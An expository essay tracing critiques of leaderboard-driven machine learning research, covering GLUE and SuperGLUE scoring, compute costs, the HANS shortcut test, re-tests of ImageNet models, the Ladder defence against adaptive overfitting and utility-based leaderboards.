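# Critiques of leaderboard-driven machine learning research, from 2019 to the Chatbot Arena disputes

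## Before 2019: how leaderboards came to organise machine learning research

A leaderboard in machine learning is a public ranking of models, usually by their score on a benchmark, which combines a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule. The best reported score on a benchmark is the state of the art, or SOTA, and "SOTA-chasing" is research aimed mainly at beating it. Between 2019 and 2021, some researchers argued that this competition rewarded narrow gains and neglected what users need. Similar complaints arose in 2025 about Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by its visitors' votes. The practice being criticised dates from the 1980s, and its founders meant it to guard against hype.

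### How a shared benchmark works

Suppose a researcher wants a program that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. People first label several thousand reviews by hand. The researcher gives some of these, the training data, to a learning algorithm, which adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the model's labels mostly match the human ones. A model with enough parameters can memorise the training reviews, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it can label others. The researcher therefore keeps some of the labelled reviews out of training, as a held-out test set, and measures the share that the model labels correctly. This share, called the accuracy, is an estimate of how well the model will label new reviews.

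To turn this into a benchmark, an organiser releases the training data, chooses the metric (here, accuracy), scores everyone's model on the same test set and publishes the results ranked by score.

The main hazard is overfitting, in which a model improves on the test, or on its particular kind of data, without improving as much elsewhere. This can happen even if no test examples are used in training. If a researcher tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on the test set, the researcher has used the test answers to make a choice, and part of that version's lead may be luck with those examples. To guard against this, researchers usually choose among versions using a third portion of the data, the development set, and leave the test set alone until the end.

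Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that researchers put test sets on the internet, although statistical theory called for keeping them locked away. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and each paper may rest on many unreported trials.

### From speech recognition to ImageNet

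Bill Highleyman outlined many of the principles of benchmarking in a 1959 doctoral thesis on handwritten characters, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), but they became the norm only with US government funding. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the IBM speech researcher, describes how this happened. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter accusing speech recognition researchers of living off "glamour" and "deceit". Pierce wrote that they built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything certain from the failures. Most American companies and universities then restricted themselves to very limited problems or left the field.

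Jelinek's group at IBM got round the objection by comparing algorithms on the same training and test material, with an automatic measure fixed beforehand. In 1986 Charles Wayne, who was starting a speech programme at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), took up the idea and made research groups compete on these terms. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes speech and text data, dates the first of DARPA's benchmark tests to March 1987. Church and Hestness (2019) claim in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

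Some researchers complained that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. By Liberman's account, they came round because the method did more than reassure sceptics. Newcomers received a well-defined task and the data needed to attempt it. Groups that had worked apart now had common goals, and funders could watch error rates fall year by year even when there was no product to sell. The tests also made it easy to judge an idea. *More than Marketing?* (2024) describes this way of working as "hill climbing", in which researchers change something, measure again and keep the change if the score improves. Liberman credits workable speech recognition and machine translation to decades of small improvements accumulated this way, without any major breakthrough. The small gains that later critics held against the system were therefore what it was expected to produce.

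The wider field of machine learning adopted the practice at about the same time. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces it partly to David Aha, a graduate student who put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. Researchers had long split data into training and test portions, but it was new for many people to reuse the same split as an ongoing contest.

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with an annual competition from 2010 to 2017, did more than any other contest for the reputation of benchmarks. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet achieved a breakthrough error rate on it. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats that result as the widely acknowledged start of the field's turn to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Many researchers had looked down on such networks. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a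 machine learning researcher, argues in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that changing their minds took a striking result on a test everyone understood, and that without such benchmarks the change might have come many years later or never.

That is a participant's judgement, and it can't be tested without rerunning the 2010s without ImageNet. Hardt, who also thinks benchmarks drove progress, concedes that their success is more an observation made in hindsight than a scientific finding. Still, the episode is good evidence for one benefit of benchmarks, that an unfashionable method could gain attention through its score alone.

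### One submission to GLUE

By 2018 the most prominent contest in language research was GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled it from nine existing English datasets, hoping to reward models whose knowledge of language carried over from one task to another. Their best system scored 70.0 out of 100.

In October 2018, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented a Google language model of the same name that scored 80.5 on GLUE. The model was trained in two stages. In pretraining, the researchers took about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, hid 15% of the word pieces at random and trained the network to fill them in. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence followed another. Neither exercise needs human labels, so the supply of training text is enormous. In the second stage, fine-tuning, they copied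 the pretrained network for each GLUE task, added one small output layer and trained the whole network on that task's labelled examples. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors, so a laboratory that could not afford the pretraining could download the pretrained network and compete.

To enter, a team runs its system on the unlabelled test examples and uploads the predictions to the GLUE website, which compares them with the correct labels and returns a score for each task. The table below shows the scores for BERT's larger version. The last column gives a human baseline from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), which also lists BERT's results in full.

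| Task | What the system must judge | Training / test examples | Measure | BERT | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 8,500 / 1,000 | Matthews correlation | 60.5 | 66.4 |
| SST-2 | Is the film-review sentence positive? | 67,000 / 1,800 | Accuracy | 94.9 | 97.8 |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 / 1,700 | Accuracy and F1 | 87.35 | 83.55 |
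| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 7,000 / 1,400 | Two correlations | 87.05 | 92.65 |
| QQP | Do two questions from the site Quora mean the same? | 364,000 / 391,000 | Accuracy and F1 | 80.7 | 69.95 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence imply another, contradict it or neither? | 393,000 / 20,000 | Accuracy on familiar and on new genres | 86.3 | 92.4 |
| QNLI | Does a Wikipedia sentence answer the question? | 105,000 / 5,400 | Accuracy | 92.7 | 91.2 |
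| RTE | Does one passage imply another? | 2,500 / 3,000 | Accuracy | 70.1 | 93.6 |
| WNLI | What does the pronoun refer to? | 634 / 146 | Accuracy | 65.1 | 95.9 |

F1 is a measure that balances false alarms against misses. The Matthews correlation does a similar job for lopsided data, and uninformed guessing earns 0 on it. Where a task has two measures, the site first averages them: BERT's 85.4 and 89.3 on MRPC become 87.35. Then it averages the nine task scores with equal weight:

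(60.5 + 94.9 + 87.35 + 87.05 + 80.7 + 86.3 + 92.7 + 70.1 + 65.1) ÷ 9 = 80.5

That single number fixed BERT's place in the ranking, above OpenAI's GPT at 72.8.

GLUE's single average is convenient, but it gives equal weight to tasks that differ widely in size and scoring. WNLI's 146 test examples count for as much as QQP's 391,000, and a score of 50 is no better than chance on SST-2 but shows real skill on CoLA. BERT's 65.1 on WNLI is exactly what a program would earn by always giving the most common answer, so one of the nine scores in its average reflects no language ability. Devlin and colleagues considered WNLI faulty and left it out of their own table, where the same system averages 82.1. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) openly state in *SuperGLUE*, the follow-up benchmark, that they weighted tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for doing otherwise.

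An average can also hide where an improvement comes from. By May 2019 BigBird, a descendant of BERT, had raised the record to 83.9, an average lead of 3.4 points over BERT. Summed over the nine tasks, the lead was 30 points, and 15 of those came from RTE. Nangia and Bowman suggest that BigBird did well on RTE because its makers trained it jointly on MNLI, a related and far larger dataset. This technique is legitimate and may well be useful, but the resulting gain is much more specific than a 3.4-point improvement in language understanding.

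The organisers also knew about overfitting, so they kept some test labels entirely private and limited each user to two submissions a day. For SuperGLUE, they added a limit of six a month.

### Passing the human baselines

Nangia and Bowman estimated human performance on GLUE to find out how much models could still improve. They hired non-expert workers, showed them 20 practice examples per task, and took the majority answer from five people on each of up to 500 test examples. The workers scored 87.1, which Nangia and Bowman called a conservative estimate. On QQP the workers scored far below BERT, but BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, while the workers had little more than a page of instructions that matched the official labels poorly.

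In early July 2019, fifteen months after the GLUE benchmark was published, its leading score reached 88.4. The same models did far worse on GLUE's hand-written diagnostic examples, which test the handling of features such as negation and quantifiers. They scored 0.42 on a correlation scale, while human experts averaged 0.80. This gap was evidence against reading the 88.4 as a sign that machines now understood English better than people did.

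The organisers responded with SuperGLUE. They collected about 30 proposals for tasks, discarded those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without special training, and settled on eight. Humans scored 89.8 and the best BERT-based system 71.5. Wang and colleagues expected the gaps to be hard to close, but they lasted about twenty months. Facebook's RoBERTa reached 84.6, according to Microsoft's slides for *DeBERTa*, and Google's T5 reached 89.3. Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, reports that a Google system first passed the human score on 5 January 2021, with 90.2. A day later Microsoft's DeBERTa took first place with 90.3, as He, Liu and colleagues (2020) report in a revised version of *DeBERTa*. That score came from an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models; a single DeBERTa model scored 89.9.

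A lead of 0.1 points over humans is less significant than it looks. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) notes that part of the human baseline rests on random samples of 100 test examples, with five workers voting on each. On a task scored by accuracy, one more correct human answer out of 100 would have raised the human average by an eighth of a point, enough to erase the single model's lead. Sampling doesn't explain the 18-point rise from 71.5. Samuel Bowman, who worked on both benchmarks, told VentureBeat (*AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*) that there was no reason to expect SuperGLUE to detect much further progress. Microsoft's own team said its model was by no means at a human level of language understanding.

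Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A leaderboard deliberately makes its measure a target. Researchers may then raise the score by fitting their models to the test. In 2019, others began to check for this by re-testing ImageNet models on new photographs. Researchers may also improve a real ability that matters little outside the contest, or improve one by making their models slower or more expensive, which the ranking does not measure. The disputes that followed were about whether a higher score is a real gain and, if it is, whether users want it.

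## 2019–2020: the charge that record scores rewarded narrow gains

In the year after BERT appeared, larger models overtook it on the language leaderboards. XLNet came out in June 2019, RoBERTa in July and T5 in October. All were transformers, the same type of neural network as BERT, and all learned from much more text. On 30 June 2019, the computational linguist Anna Rogers published a blog post called "How the Transformers broke NLP leaderboards" (NLP is natural language processing). She argued, as the AI news site TOPBOTS paraphrased it, that a record achieved with just more data and computing power is not research news. Sebastian Ruder of DeepMind took a milder view, pointing out that the huge models also helped researchers see the limits of the current approach.

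*The Benchmarking Epistemology* says that researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it outperforms the state of the art. The complaint mattered because this justification works only if the algorithm itself raised the score.

### Ideas, text and computing power in one number

GLUE and SuperGLUE let each laboratory choose its own pretraining text. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, estimated that BERT used 3.3 billion words, XLNet 13 billion, RoBERTa 28 billion and T5 130 billion. T5 scored far above BERT on SuperGLUE, but the two models had similar architectures and training tasks and differed mainly in scale. Linzen argued that a ranking of such models compares combinations of architecture, text and computing power.

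Aßenmacher and Heumann (2020), in *On the comparability of pre-trained language models*, tried to separate these ingredients and concluded that nobody could do so completely. BERT's larger version and XLNet each had 340 million parameters. Aßenmacher and Heumann estimated that XLNet's pretraining took five to twelve times as much computation as BERT's, depending on which generation of Google's processors BERT had used. The amount of text is also uncertain, since they put XLNet's corpus at 126 gigabytes and Linzen put it at 78.

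RoBERTa kept BERT's basic design but tuned the training settings, dropped next-sentence prediction and added training text. It was competitive with XLNet, which had introduced a new training objective, so XLNet's lead over BERT was weak evidence that the new objective was better. The XLNet paper did include a fairer test, with six versions the size of BERT's smaller model trained on a comparable amount of text, but the leaderboard showed only the final score.

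Linzen accepted that this need not trouble an engineer who wants the best available model for a product. It matters more to someone who wants to know which designs learn language well. People hear fewer than 100 million words before adulthood, so T5's corpus was at least 1,300 times larger than that. A design that learned well from a few dozen million words would have ranked far below T5, and researchers would have had little reason to pursue it. Some answer that children also learn by seeing and doing, but Linzen doubted that any plausible amount of such experience could make up the difference, and wanted researchers to test this by training models on images as well as text.

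Linzen wanted to keep leaderboards because a shared metric lets groups with different skills divide the work. His proposed "Generalization Leaderboard" would train every model on the same modest corpus, with some versions under 100 million words, and repeat the comparison in several languages. Experts would write the test examples, and nobody could fine-tune a model on the benchmark's data.

A good objection to Rogers and Linzen is that scale was the discovery. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that exploit computation had been the most effective across 70 years of AI research. On this view, the fact that a familiar design kept improving with more text was an important finding, and the later success of large language models supports this view. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter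 lesson' for LLMs*, replies that these models needed more data as well as more computation, and that the data contain a great deal of human knowledge. If so, a narrower form of the 2019 complaint still holds, because although scale may be a real advance, a ranking that omits both data and computation cannot show how much either contributed.

### What a record cost

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, accused researchers of "buying" stronger results. Writing from the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, they estimated the cost of a result R with a simple formula:

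Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

Here E is the cost of running the model on one example, D is the size of the training dataset, and H is the number of experiments with different settings. The factors multiply, so doubling all three raises the total cost about eightfold. But a linear gain in accuracy generally requires an exponentially larger model, and similar patterns hold for data and experiments.

All three factors had grown quickly. XLNet cost $250,000 to train, by some estimates, and in one project Google researchers trained over 12,800 networks while searching for a better design. Schwartz and colleagues blamed the pursuit of records for the trend, since leaderboards usually left out cost. They also sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and found that the main claim was about accuracy in 90% of the papers from ACL (a language conference), 80% from NeurIPS (machine learning) and 75% from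 CVPR (computer vision). The sample shows how few researchers were competing on efficiency, but it is small and can't show that leaderboards caused the preference for accuracy.

Schwartz and colleagues proposed that papers report the number of floating-point operations, essentially the additions and multiplications, needed to produce a result. Carbon emissions depend on the local electricity supply, and running time depends on the hardware, so neither allows a fair comparison between laboratories. A count of operations does, although it ignores memory use and varies with how well the programmers wrote the code. They thought expensive research was valuable and should continue, but they considered it too dominant and feared that it shut out students and researchers without large budgets.

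Readers had particular trouble finding out H, the number of experiments. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) checked fifty random papers from a 2018 language conference and found that only 10% gave the number of trials used to choose a model's hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that the researcher fixes before training). Papers usually reported only the chosen version's test score, so readers could not tell whether it was the best of three versions or three hundred.

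Dodge and colleagues proposed that researchers publish a curve showing the best development score they would expect from each budget. Suppose a researcher draws settings at random, trains a model with each and records the scores. The expected best score from n trials is then:

E[best of n] = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

V is the score of a single trial, and the sum runs over the scores v that the researcher observed. P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less. The best of n trials scores v or less only if all n trials do, so this share is raised to the power n. Subtracting the second term leaves the probability that the best score is exactly v.

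If four trials score 70, 72, 74 and 80, the formula gives 74, their mean, for a budget of one trial, 76 for two and 78 for four. The method is the same at every point on the curve, so the four-point gain comes entirely from running more trials. Drawing the curve requires no extra experiments, because the data come from trials that would otherwise be discarded.

Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical technique, and a convolutional neural network on sorting film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. The network's best development accuracy was 40.5%, against 39.8% for logistic regression, so it would have won under the conventional comparison of best scores. But with fewer than 10 trials, logistic regression had the higher expected score. They also needed 55 trials and 18 days on a graphics processor for their expected score to match the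 published result of a well-known question-answering model, whose developers had not reported how they tuned it.

On GLUE, the top models could be a tenth of a point apart, while a single model's development and test scores could differ by a point or more. A team trying to match BERT's results reported the best of 20 or 100 random starting points. A tiny lead is poor evidence that one model's design is better when the models' computing budgets are unknown.

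*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the estimator behind the curve is biased, tends to come out too low and gives poor confidence intervals. In the example above, the formula gives 76 for two trials because it allows the same trial to be drawn twice, whereas the average best score over the six distinct pairs is 76.7. Tang and colleagues supplied an unbiased replacement. A harder problem, which Dodge and colleagues acknowledged, is that equal numbers of trials may still be unfair, because researchers know from experience which settings suit a familiar model and nobody can count that experience as part of the budget.

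### A shortcut that the standard test missed

A model's gain may be in the wrong skill, even if the gain took little compute and was fully documented. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for this problem in MNLI, the GLUE task in which a model judges whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that models used the shortcut of answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence occurred in the first. Yes is the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but the shortcut also gives yes, wrongly, if the first sentence becomes "The actor was paid by the judge".

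MNLI's training data encouraged the shortcut, which gave the right answer in 2,158 of the examples where the words overlapped completely and the wrong answer in 261. The test examples came from the same collection process, so a model that relied on the shortcut was likely to do well on them too.

McCoy and colleagues therefore built a separate test, called HANS, for three versions of the shortcut. The broadest is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of its words. Another is to assume that it implies any unbroken run of its words, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". The last is to assume that it implies any complete grammatical unit within it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". For each version, they wrote five sentence templates where the shortcut works and five where it fails, then generated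 1,000 examples from each, or 30,000 in all. They chose words that made every sentence plausible, so that a model could not use absurdity as a clue to the answer, and used only verbs common enough in MNLI's training data.

They trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS without further training. All four were almost always right when the shortcut gave the correct answer. When the shortcut gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT did noticeably better than the others on two of the three versions of the shortcut but remained far below chance. It scored 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object.

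Ordinary online workers averaged 76% on HANS and linguists 97%, so the test was not impossibly hard. The workers did about equally well whether the right answer was yes or no, but the models' errors were almost all on examples where the right answer was no, as expected if they relied on the shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates to the training data, an increase of about 8%, and retrained the models. Most now did very well on HANS. Their scores on the standard test, however, gave little sign of this:

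| Model | How it represents a sentence | MNLI accuracy | MNLI accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Transformer pretrained on a large corpus | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| ESIM | Sequence of words | 77.3% | 77.6% |
| DA | Collection of words without order | 72.4% | 66.0% |
| SPINN | Grammatical tree | 67.0% | 63.9% |

BERT went from failing the HANS sentences to handling them well, but its MNLI score rose by only 0.3 points. SPINN also improved on HANS, but its MNLI score fell by 3.1 points. Anyone choosing between the old and new versions by MNLI score would have had little reason to prefer the new BERT and would have rejected the new SPINN.

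The retraining does not prove that the models had learned grammar. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data, BERT handled some unfamiliar types but scored 0% on others. It did improve on an outside set of sentences with different vocabulary, so it had not simply memorised templates. The experiment is strong evidence that a model could score well on this benchmark despite a basic failure. It is weaker evidence against leaderboards themselves, because the fault lay largely in the training data, which a researcher who never entered a contest could also have used.

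### Running the comparisons again

Two groups repeated published comparisons under equal conditions. If record scores often reflected unequal effort, some of the reported progress should disappear.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, studied 18 recent neural recommender systems, which predict what a person will want from the past choices of many people. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, according to *Current Issues with Transfer Learning in NLP* (2019). Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, extended the work to 12 reproducible systems from prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018. They compared each with the same set of simple methods, some of which just recommend what similar users liked. Simple methods could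 beat 11 of the 12 neural systems, and none of the 12 was consistently better than older techniques that also learn from data.

*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave et al., 2020) found much the same in metric learning, where researchers train a network to place similar images close together so that a program can, for example, find other photographs of the same product. Papers had reported dramatic improvements over the years, but Musgrave and colleagues found that researchers had often compared a new method with an old one while also changing the network, the optimiser or the way they altered the training images. Some used misleading measures of accuracy, and some tuned their methods on the test data. When Musgrave and colleagues corrected these problems, the newest methods were only marginally better than the classic ones, and sometimes no better.

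These are the most damaging results of the period because they concern whole lines of research that had reported steady progress. But SOTA-chasing is more to blame than leaderboards. In both fields, researchers ran their own comparisons for each paper and had a strong incentive to tune the new method more than the old one. An organiser who fixed the measure and hid the test answers, as GLUE's did, would have prevented some of the faults that Musgrave and colleagues found.

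### Baidu's extra submissions, and the Ladder

Hiding the test answers doesn't protect them completely, because every score an organiser returns reveals something about them. For this reason, ImageNet's organisers allowed each group only two submissions a week to their test server. On 2 June 2015, they announced that a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

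The organisers reasoned that the extra feedback might have helped the team refine its system, according to *Rule breach gets Baidu team sidelined in AI contest* (2015). They told other researchers not to compare Baidu's results with anyone else's, and asked the team to stay out of the contest for a year. Baidu first said it had made an "honest mistake", the South China Morning Post reported, but its own inquiry found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit. The company dismissed Ren Wu, who had led the team and earlier apologised. Wu then told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless.

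A contestant can exploit such feedback without knowing anything about the subject. If a contest has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and someone submits 200 sheets of random answers, about half the sheets will score above 50% by luck. If the contestant keeps those and answers each question by majority vote among them, the combined sheet will score about 60% on the contest's questions but still about 50% on new ones.

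Three months before ImageNet's organisers first reported the breach, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, had proposed a defence. The Ladder is a rule for deciding which score a contestant sees:

1. The organiser stores the best score that the contestant has seen so far and sets a margin, say one point.
2. When a new submission arrives, the organiser computes its score privately.
3. If the new score beats the stored one by more than the margin, the contestant sees it, rounded to the nearest point, and it becomes the stored score.
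4. Otherwise the contestant sees the old score again.

If the stored score is 80, the leaderboard still displays 80 for a submission that scores 80.6, but displays 82 for one that scores 81.7. The random guesser would see the same number after nearly every sheet and so could not tell the lucky ones from the unlucky ones. Blum and Hardt also gave a version that replaces the preset margin with a test of whether the improvement is statistically significant. They proved limits on how far the displayed score could differ from the true one, and tested the rule on real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions.

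The rule also hides real improvements smaller than the margin. A one-point margin would have hidden many of the gains near the top of GLUE. The rule is weaker against a contestant with many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the same guaranteed accuracy. An organiser would need about 30 times as many test examples to offset 30 accounts like Baidu's.

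### Why scores fell and rankings held

The heavy reuse of the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets, like the Baidu case, gave researchers reason to suspect that many records came partly from overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by following the original procedures to collect new photographs for both benchmarks and running existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the models ranked in nearly the same order, and gains on the old tests went with larger gains on the new ones.

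The newest models' lead over older ones did not shrink on the new photographs. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old test photographs, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, and with it some or all of their lead, because they were developed after those photographs had been reused the most. The result fits the explanation Recht and colleagues favoured, that the new photographs were slightly harder and this hurt every model.

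To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the old test has 80% easy photographs and 20% hard ones. Model A gets 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, for a total of 84%. Model B gets 97% and 50%, for a total of 87.6%. Now suppose that 40% of the photographs in the new test are hard. A falls to 73% and B to 78.2%. Both lose about ten points, although neither has overfitted. B stays ahead, and its lead grows from 3.6 points to 5.2.

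Kaggle contests allowed a broader check. During a contest, competitors see their scores on one part of the test data, and the organisers hold back another part for the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared scores on the two parts across about a hundred contests and, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This is in some ways better evidence than the new photographs, because both parts of the data came from the same source and neither was designed to be harder.

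Test sets also withstand reuse better than the random-guessing example suggests. They often have 10,000 examples or more, so luck affects scores less, and most researchers are trying to build a better model rather than extract the answers. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) points out that theory also predicts less harm from reuse when there are many possible labels. ImageNet has 1,000. The paper studied a related problem, overfitting while tuning a model's settings, and found none in about 60% of searches. The overfitting in the other 40% is a reason to keep a separate test set, but it doesn't suggest that tuning usually misleads.

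Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has built a general defence of benchmarks on such results. He concedes that accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but holds that model rankings carry over surprisingly well. In the boldest test, researchers assembled ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as possible. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of a benchmark is its ranking of models.

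This answers the suspicion that ImageNet's records were mostly overfitting, but it is a weaker answer to Rogers and Linzen because the ImageNot researchers trained every design on the same data. Linzen wanted this for language models, but GLUE did not require it. In language research, rankings do not always hold. Dodge and colleagues cite several studies in which reshuffling the standard training and test examples changed the order of the models. A test aimed at a particular shortcut can change it too. SPINN came last of the four models on MNLI but did better than the other three, including BERT, on the HANS examples that exposed the unbroken-run shortcut.

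## 2020: the argument that leaderboards and users value different things

The re-tests of ImageNet models suggested that a higher score usually meant a better model, but a better model can still be a poor choice for the person who has to run it. In November 2020, Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky of Stanford University used microeconomics to explain why in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*. The opinion paper reports no experiments, but it specifies what a ranking by accuracy leaves out.

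### Two utility functions

In economics, the utility of a good is the benefit a consumer gets from it. Economists sometimes express this as a number. If someone assigns 10 to two apples and 8 to an orange, the numbers show that the person prefers the apples and by how much. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat both practitioners, the people who use language models, and the leaderboard as consumers of models. They admit that treating an inanimate thing as a consumer is unorthodox, but it lets them write a utility function for each and compare the two.

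For a model m, the functions are:

Leaderboard: U_L(m) = f(rank of m)

Practitioner: U_P(m) = g(accuracy, compactness, speed, energy efficiency, robustness, fairness, …)

Nobody knows the exact shape of f or g, and g differs from one practitioner to the next. The argument requires only that a better rank never lowers U_L, and that improving one of the qualities in g never lowers U_P if the others stay the same. Where less of a quality is better, g uses its opposite (compactness instead of size, for example), so that more is always better.

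Both functions rise with accuracy, but U_L rises only when a model overtakes a rival. Suppose the top two models on a leaderboard score 92.0 and 90.0, and the team in second place raises its score to 91.9. The team is still second, so U_L has not changed. Another 0.2 points would put it first and raise U_L. A practitioner using the second team's model would probably care much more about the 1.9-point gain than the 0.2-point gain.

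Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think this mismatch affects what researchers build. They imagine a task on which a simple model based on short word sequences scores 78%, an older type of neural network 81% and a BERT-based model 92%. A lightweight model that scored 85% might suit many people, but it would not top the leaderboard, so researchers have little reason to make one. On the leaderboard for SNLI, a benchmark that asks whether one sentence implies another, most submissions were indeed large models that scored above 85%.

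They overstate the contrast a little when they say that any gain in accuracy benefits a practitioner. A practitioner may also face a threshold, such as having to beat the system already in use. But that threshold comes from the job, whereas the thresholds on a leaderboard depend on which other models were entered.

U_L also has no term for cost, by which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky mean anything a person gives up to use a model, including memory, energy and waiting time. GLUE's organisers saw only predictions, so they could not tell a slow model from a fast one. A model could therefore hold a record and still be useless to people who could not run it. The paper's example is GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters that set records on several tasks. Outsiders could use it only through an online service with restricted access.

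Finally, leaderboards omit how a model behaves beyond the test set. Practitioners want a model that handles misleading inputs and unfamiliar kinds of text, and that works for all groups of people. None of this affects a model's rank unless the test measures it.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge exceptions. StereoSet ranked language models by how little bias they showed, and the SNLI leaderboard listed model size but did not rank by it. They also accept that researchers build efficient models anyway. DistilBERT was 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and kept 97% of BERT's performance. They complain that leaderboards did nothing to encourage such work.

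### A constructed example

Suppose three models sort messages into urgent and not urgent, and an organiser tests each on 1,000 messages, 100 of them urgent.

| Model | Accuracy | Size | Delay per message | Urgent messages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 6 GB | 800 ms | 30 | 30 |
| B | 92% | 2 GB | 300 ms | 10 | 70 |
| C | 88% | 0.2 GB | 40 ms | 25 | 95 |

An accuracy leaderboard puts A first. Now consider a developer who wants the model to run on a phone, and who would give up three points of accuracy to save a gigabyte and one point to save 100 milliseconds:

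U = accuracy − 3 × gigabytes − milliseconds ÷ 100

A earns 94 − 18 − 8 = 68, B earns 92 − 6 − 3 = 83, and C earns 88 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 87. The developer should choose C, and A, the leaderboard's winner, comes last. The result depends on the developer's priorities. If each gigabyte subtracted only one point and each 100 milliseconds half a point, B would win with 88.5 to C's 87.6.

A hospital with its own server may not care about size or delay, but it cares a great deal about which errors the model makes, because a missed urgent message can harm a patient while a false alarm wastes a few minutes of a nurse's time. If the hospital considers one missed message as bad as 20 false alarms, A's weighted error total is 20 × 30 + 30 = 630, B's is 270 and C's is 595. B is the best choice, and it beats A whenever a missed message is more than twice as bad as a false alarm.

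Publishing a model's size and delay would be enough for the phone developer, but the hospital also needs the errors broken down by kind. Real benchmarks also combine different kinds of error in one score. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They point out that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details.

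### A leaderboard for every user

Since practitioners want different things, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concluded that no single ranking could satisfy them all. They proposed that leaderboards require every team to report figures such as training time, model size, energy efficiency and latency (the delay before an answer). Visitors could then weight the figures to re-rank the models, and filter out any that broke a limit. Dodge and colleagues had already asked researchers to report such figures voluntarily, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky thought researchers had little incentive to do so unless leaderboards required it. They hoped the change would also help poorly funded groups, which could compete on efficiency even if they could not afford to train a record-breaking model.

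An organiser could also build a ranking for a group with similar needs, such as programmers of multiplayer games, who need quick responses. This requires estimating the group's utility function. One method is to ask people what they would pay per 1,000 uses for a model that answers in 200 milliseconds, and how much more they would pay for one that answers in 100 milliseconds. The other is to record which models people use and fit a function that explains their choices, an approach economists call revealed preference. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected difficulties with the second method because companies rarely published usage figures and people often choose without full information.

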